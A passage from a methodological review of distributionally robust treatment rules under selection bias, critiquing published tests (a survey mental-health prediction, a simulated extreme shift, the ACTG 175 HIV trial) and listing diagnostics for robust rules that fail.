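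Their survey test is more realistic because the researchers did not construct the difference between the training and target data. The training data are 1.1 million responses to the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey with a response rate of 2 to 10 percent. The target is a telephone survey of 424,000 people with a response rate of 44 percent. The models predict a score from 0 to 12 for anxiety and depression. As Γ increased, error in the telephone survey fell at first and then rose, while error in the online survey rose throughout. An analyst without telephone data could not have identified the value of Γ that minimized error in the telephone survey.

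The loss function makes this test easier to pass than it looks. For a log prediction h and a score Y, it is

−hY + exp(h).

If the predicted score exp(h) is above 1, this loss is largest for people with the lowest scores, so the worst case gives them extra weight. For a group with an average score above 1, the robust prediction is the lower bound on that average or 1, whichever is larger. Earlier research had found that the online survey overstated anxiety and depression, so the method moved predictions for such groups in the right direction. If the survey had understated them, even a small increase in Γ would have made those predictions worse.

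The telephone survey also did not record the score. Sahoo and colleagues imputed it from another question, using a conversion learned from the 2018 survey in Oregon, Tennessee, Ohio and Guam. The loss is linear in Y, so replacing individual scores with correct averages does no harm. But this assumes the conversion held nationally in 2021, during the pandemic, and nobody could check that with these data.

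### A large improvement on an extreme shift

Hatt and colleagues simulated a study in which people who would benefit from treatment had about a 97.5 percent chance of being selected, and people it would harm had about a 2.5 percent chance. Their formulas imply that people who benefit make up about 15 percent of the target population but 87 percent of the study. Their robust rules cut regret in the target population by up to 40 percent compared with standard methods, and did best at Γ = 8.

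They also give 8 as the true Γ. That is large enough for the people who are harmed, whom the study under-represents, but not for those who benefit, whose odds differ from the population odds by a factor of nearly 200. This matters less than it sounds, because those who benefit need a weight of 0.17 and the set allows weights down to 0.27.

A bigger weakness is that the competing rules were all learned from a study in which treatment helps nearly everyone. In the target population, treating no one would fall short of perfect decisions by only about 0.24 on the outcome scale, while treating everyone would fall short by 3.7. The comparison does not include a rule that ignores the data, such as treating no one, and a poor rule may still do worse than that even after its regret is reduced by 40 percent.

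Their second test uses 1,056 patients from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. Only 5.8 percent of the trial's patients were women. The robust rule gives the combination of zidovudine and zalcitabine to fewer patients as Γ rises, which Hatt and colleagues interpret as accounting for women's under-representation. However, the trial estimates favour the combination for both sexes. The estimated benefit on the outcome, an immune-cell count, was 1.39 cells for women and 8.97 for men. Sex was also recorded, so a rule could treat men and women differently without allowing for hidden selection. The test had no outcomes from a target population, so it cannot show whether the rule's added caution helped patients.

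None of these tests applies a robust treatment rule to a separately recruited target population and measures the result.

### Signs that a robust rule has failed

A gain rule that equals its baseline everywhere adds nothing to it. This can be the correct solution to the problem as posed, as in the one-covariate simulation, so the analyst should check the baseline itself by comparing it with the naive rule and both constant rules in the study population. In that simulation's study population, the baseline of treating everyone scored 0.760 and the naive rule scored 0.937, which was reason enough to doubt the baseline. The analyst can also find the Γ at which the rule first becomes identical to its baseline. If that happens at 1.8 and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 2.5, the choice of baseline determines the rule over much of the range. Running the rule again with the opposite baseline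 shows whose recommended treatment depends on that choice.

A rule that treats everyone or no one may be correct, if the effect has the same sign in every group, or it may reflect a failure in training. To tell which, the analyst can start at Γ = 1, where a learned naive rule should do at least as well as both constant rules on held-out study participants, apart from sampling error. If it does no better than treating everyone, and separate regressions find a group with a clearly negative effect, the training has failed and the analyst cannot trust results at larger Γ. Yes-or-no outcomes allow an even simpler check, because any difference between max-min and naive decisions is an error.

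A small change in Γ can reverse a decision because two bounds are nearly equal or because training produced different networks. Retraining several times at the same Γ, with different random starts and data splits, shows how much of the change is noise. Under a gain rule, the guaranteed gain from departing from the baseline can only shrink as Γ grows, so once a person's decision returns to the baseline, it should stay there. If the rule treats someone at Γ = 1.1, doesn't at 1.2, and does again at 1.3, there is an estimation problem. With continuous outcomes, max-min and minimax regret decisions have no such constraint, so they can reverse more than once even without estimation error.

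An unrestricted max-min rule can choose to treat everyone or no one, so its true worst-case value cannot be lower than that of either constant rule. In the one-covariate simulation at Γ = 2, the mean worst-case values are about 0.74 for max-min, 0.65 for the naive rule and −0.1 for either constant rule, so the covariate is clearly useful. If the estimates for a real study put max-min below a constant rule, the search for the max-min rule has gone wrong. If the two values are equal, an organisation may as well adopt the constant rule, which is easier to explain and cannot overfit. To compare the rules, the analyst should estimate all the worst-case values on the same held-out people and fit the auxiliary function separately for each rule, because a cut-off fitted to one rule understates the worst-case value of another.

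A rule can pass all of these checks, which use study data, and still fail in the target population. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a worst case gives false comfort if the set of changes it covers excludes the one that occurs, and recommends basing that set on observed or clinically plausible changes. It also recommends testing not only across hospitals but also across other conditions, such as years, staffing levels and treatment protocols. If the standard of care has changed, the old data may even rank patients in the wrong order. In that case, *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* advises retraining or, if that is impossible, using the rule only for the kinds of people for whom the trial evidence is strong. It also suggests reporting benefit and harm by subgroup, because a good average can hide harm in one of them.

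A direct test of two rules in the target population can be fairly small, because it only needs people to whom the rules assign different treatments. In the voting data, the naive rule and the max-min rule at Γ = 1.2 assign different treatments to 34 percent of people. An agency could randomise the letter among a sample of them. If turnout is 30 percent without the letter and 38 percent with it, about 550 people in each arm would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.
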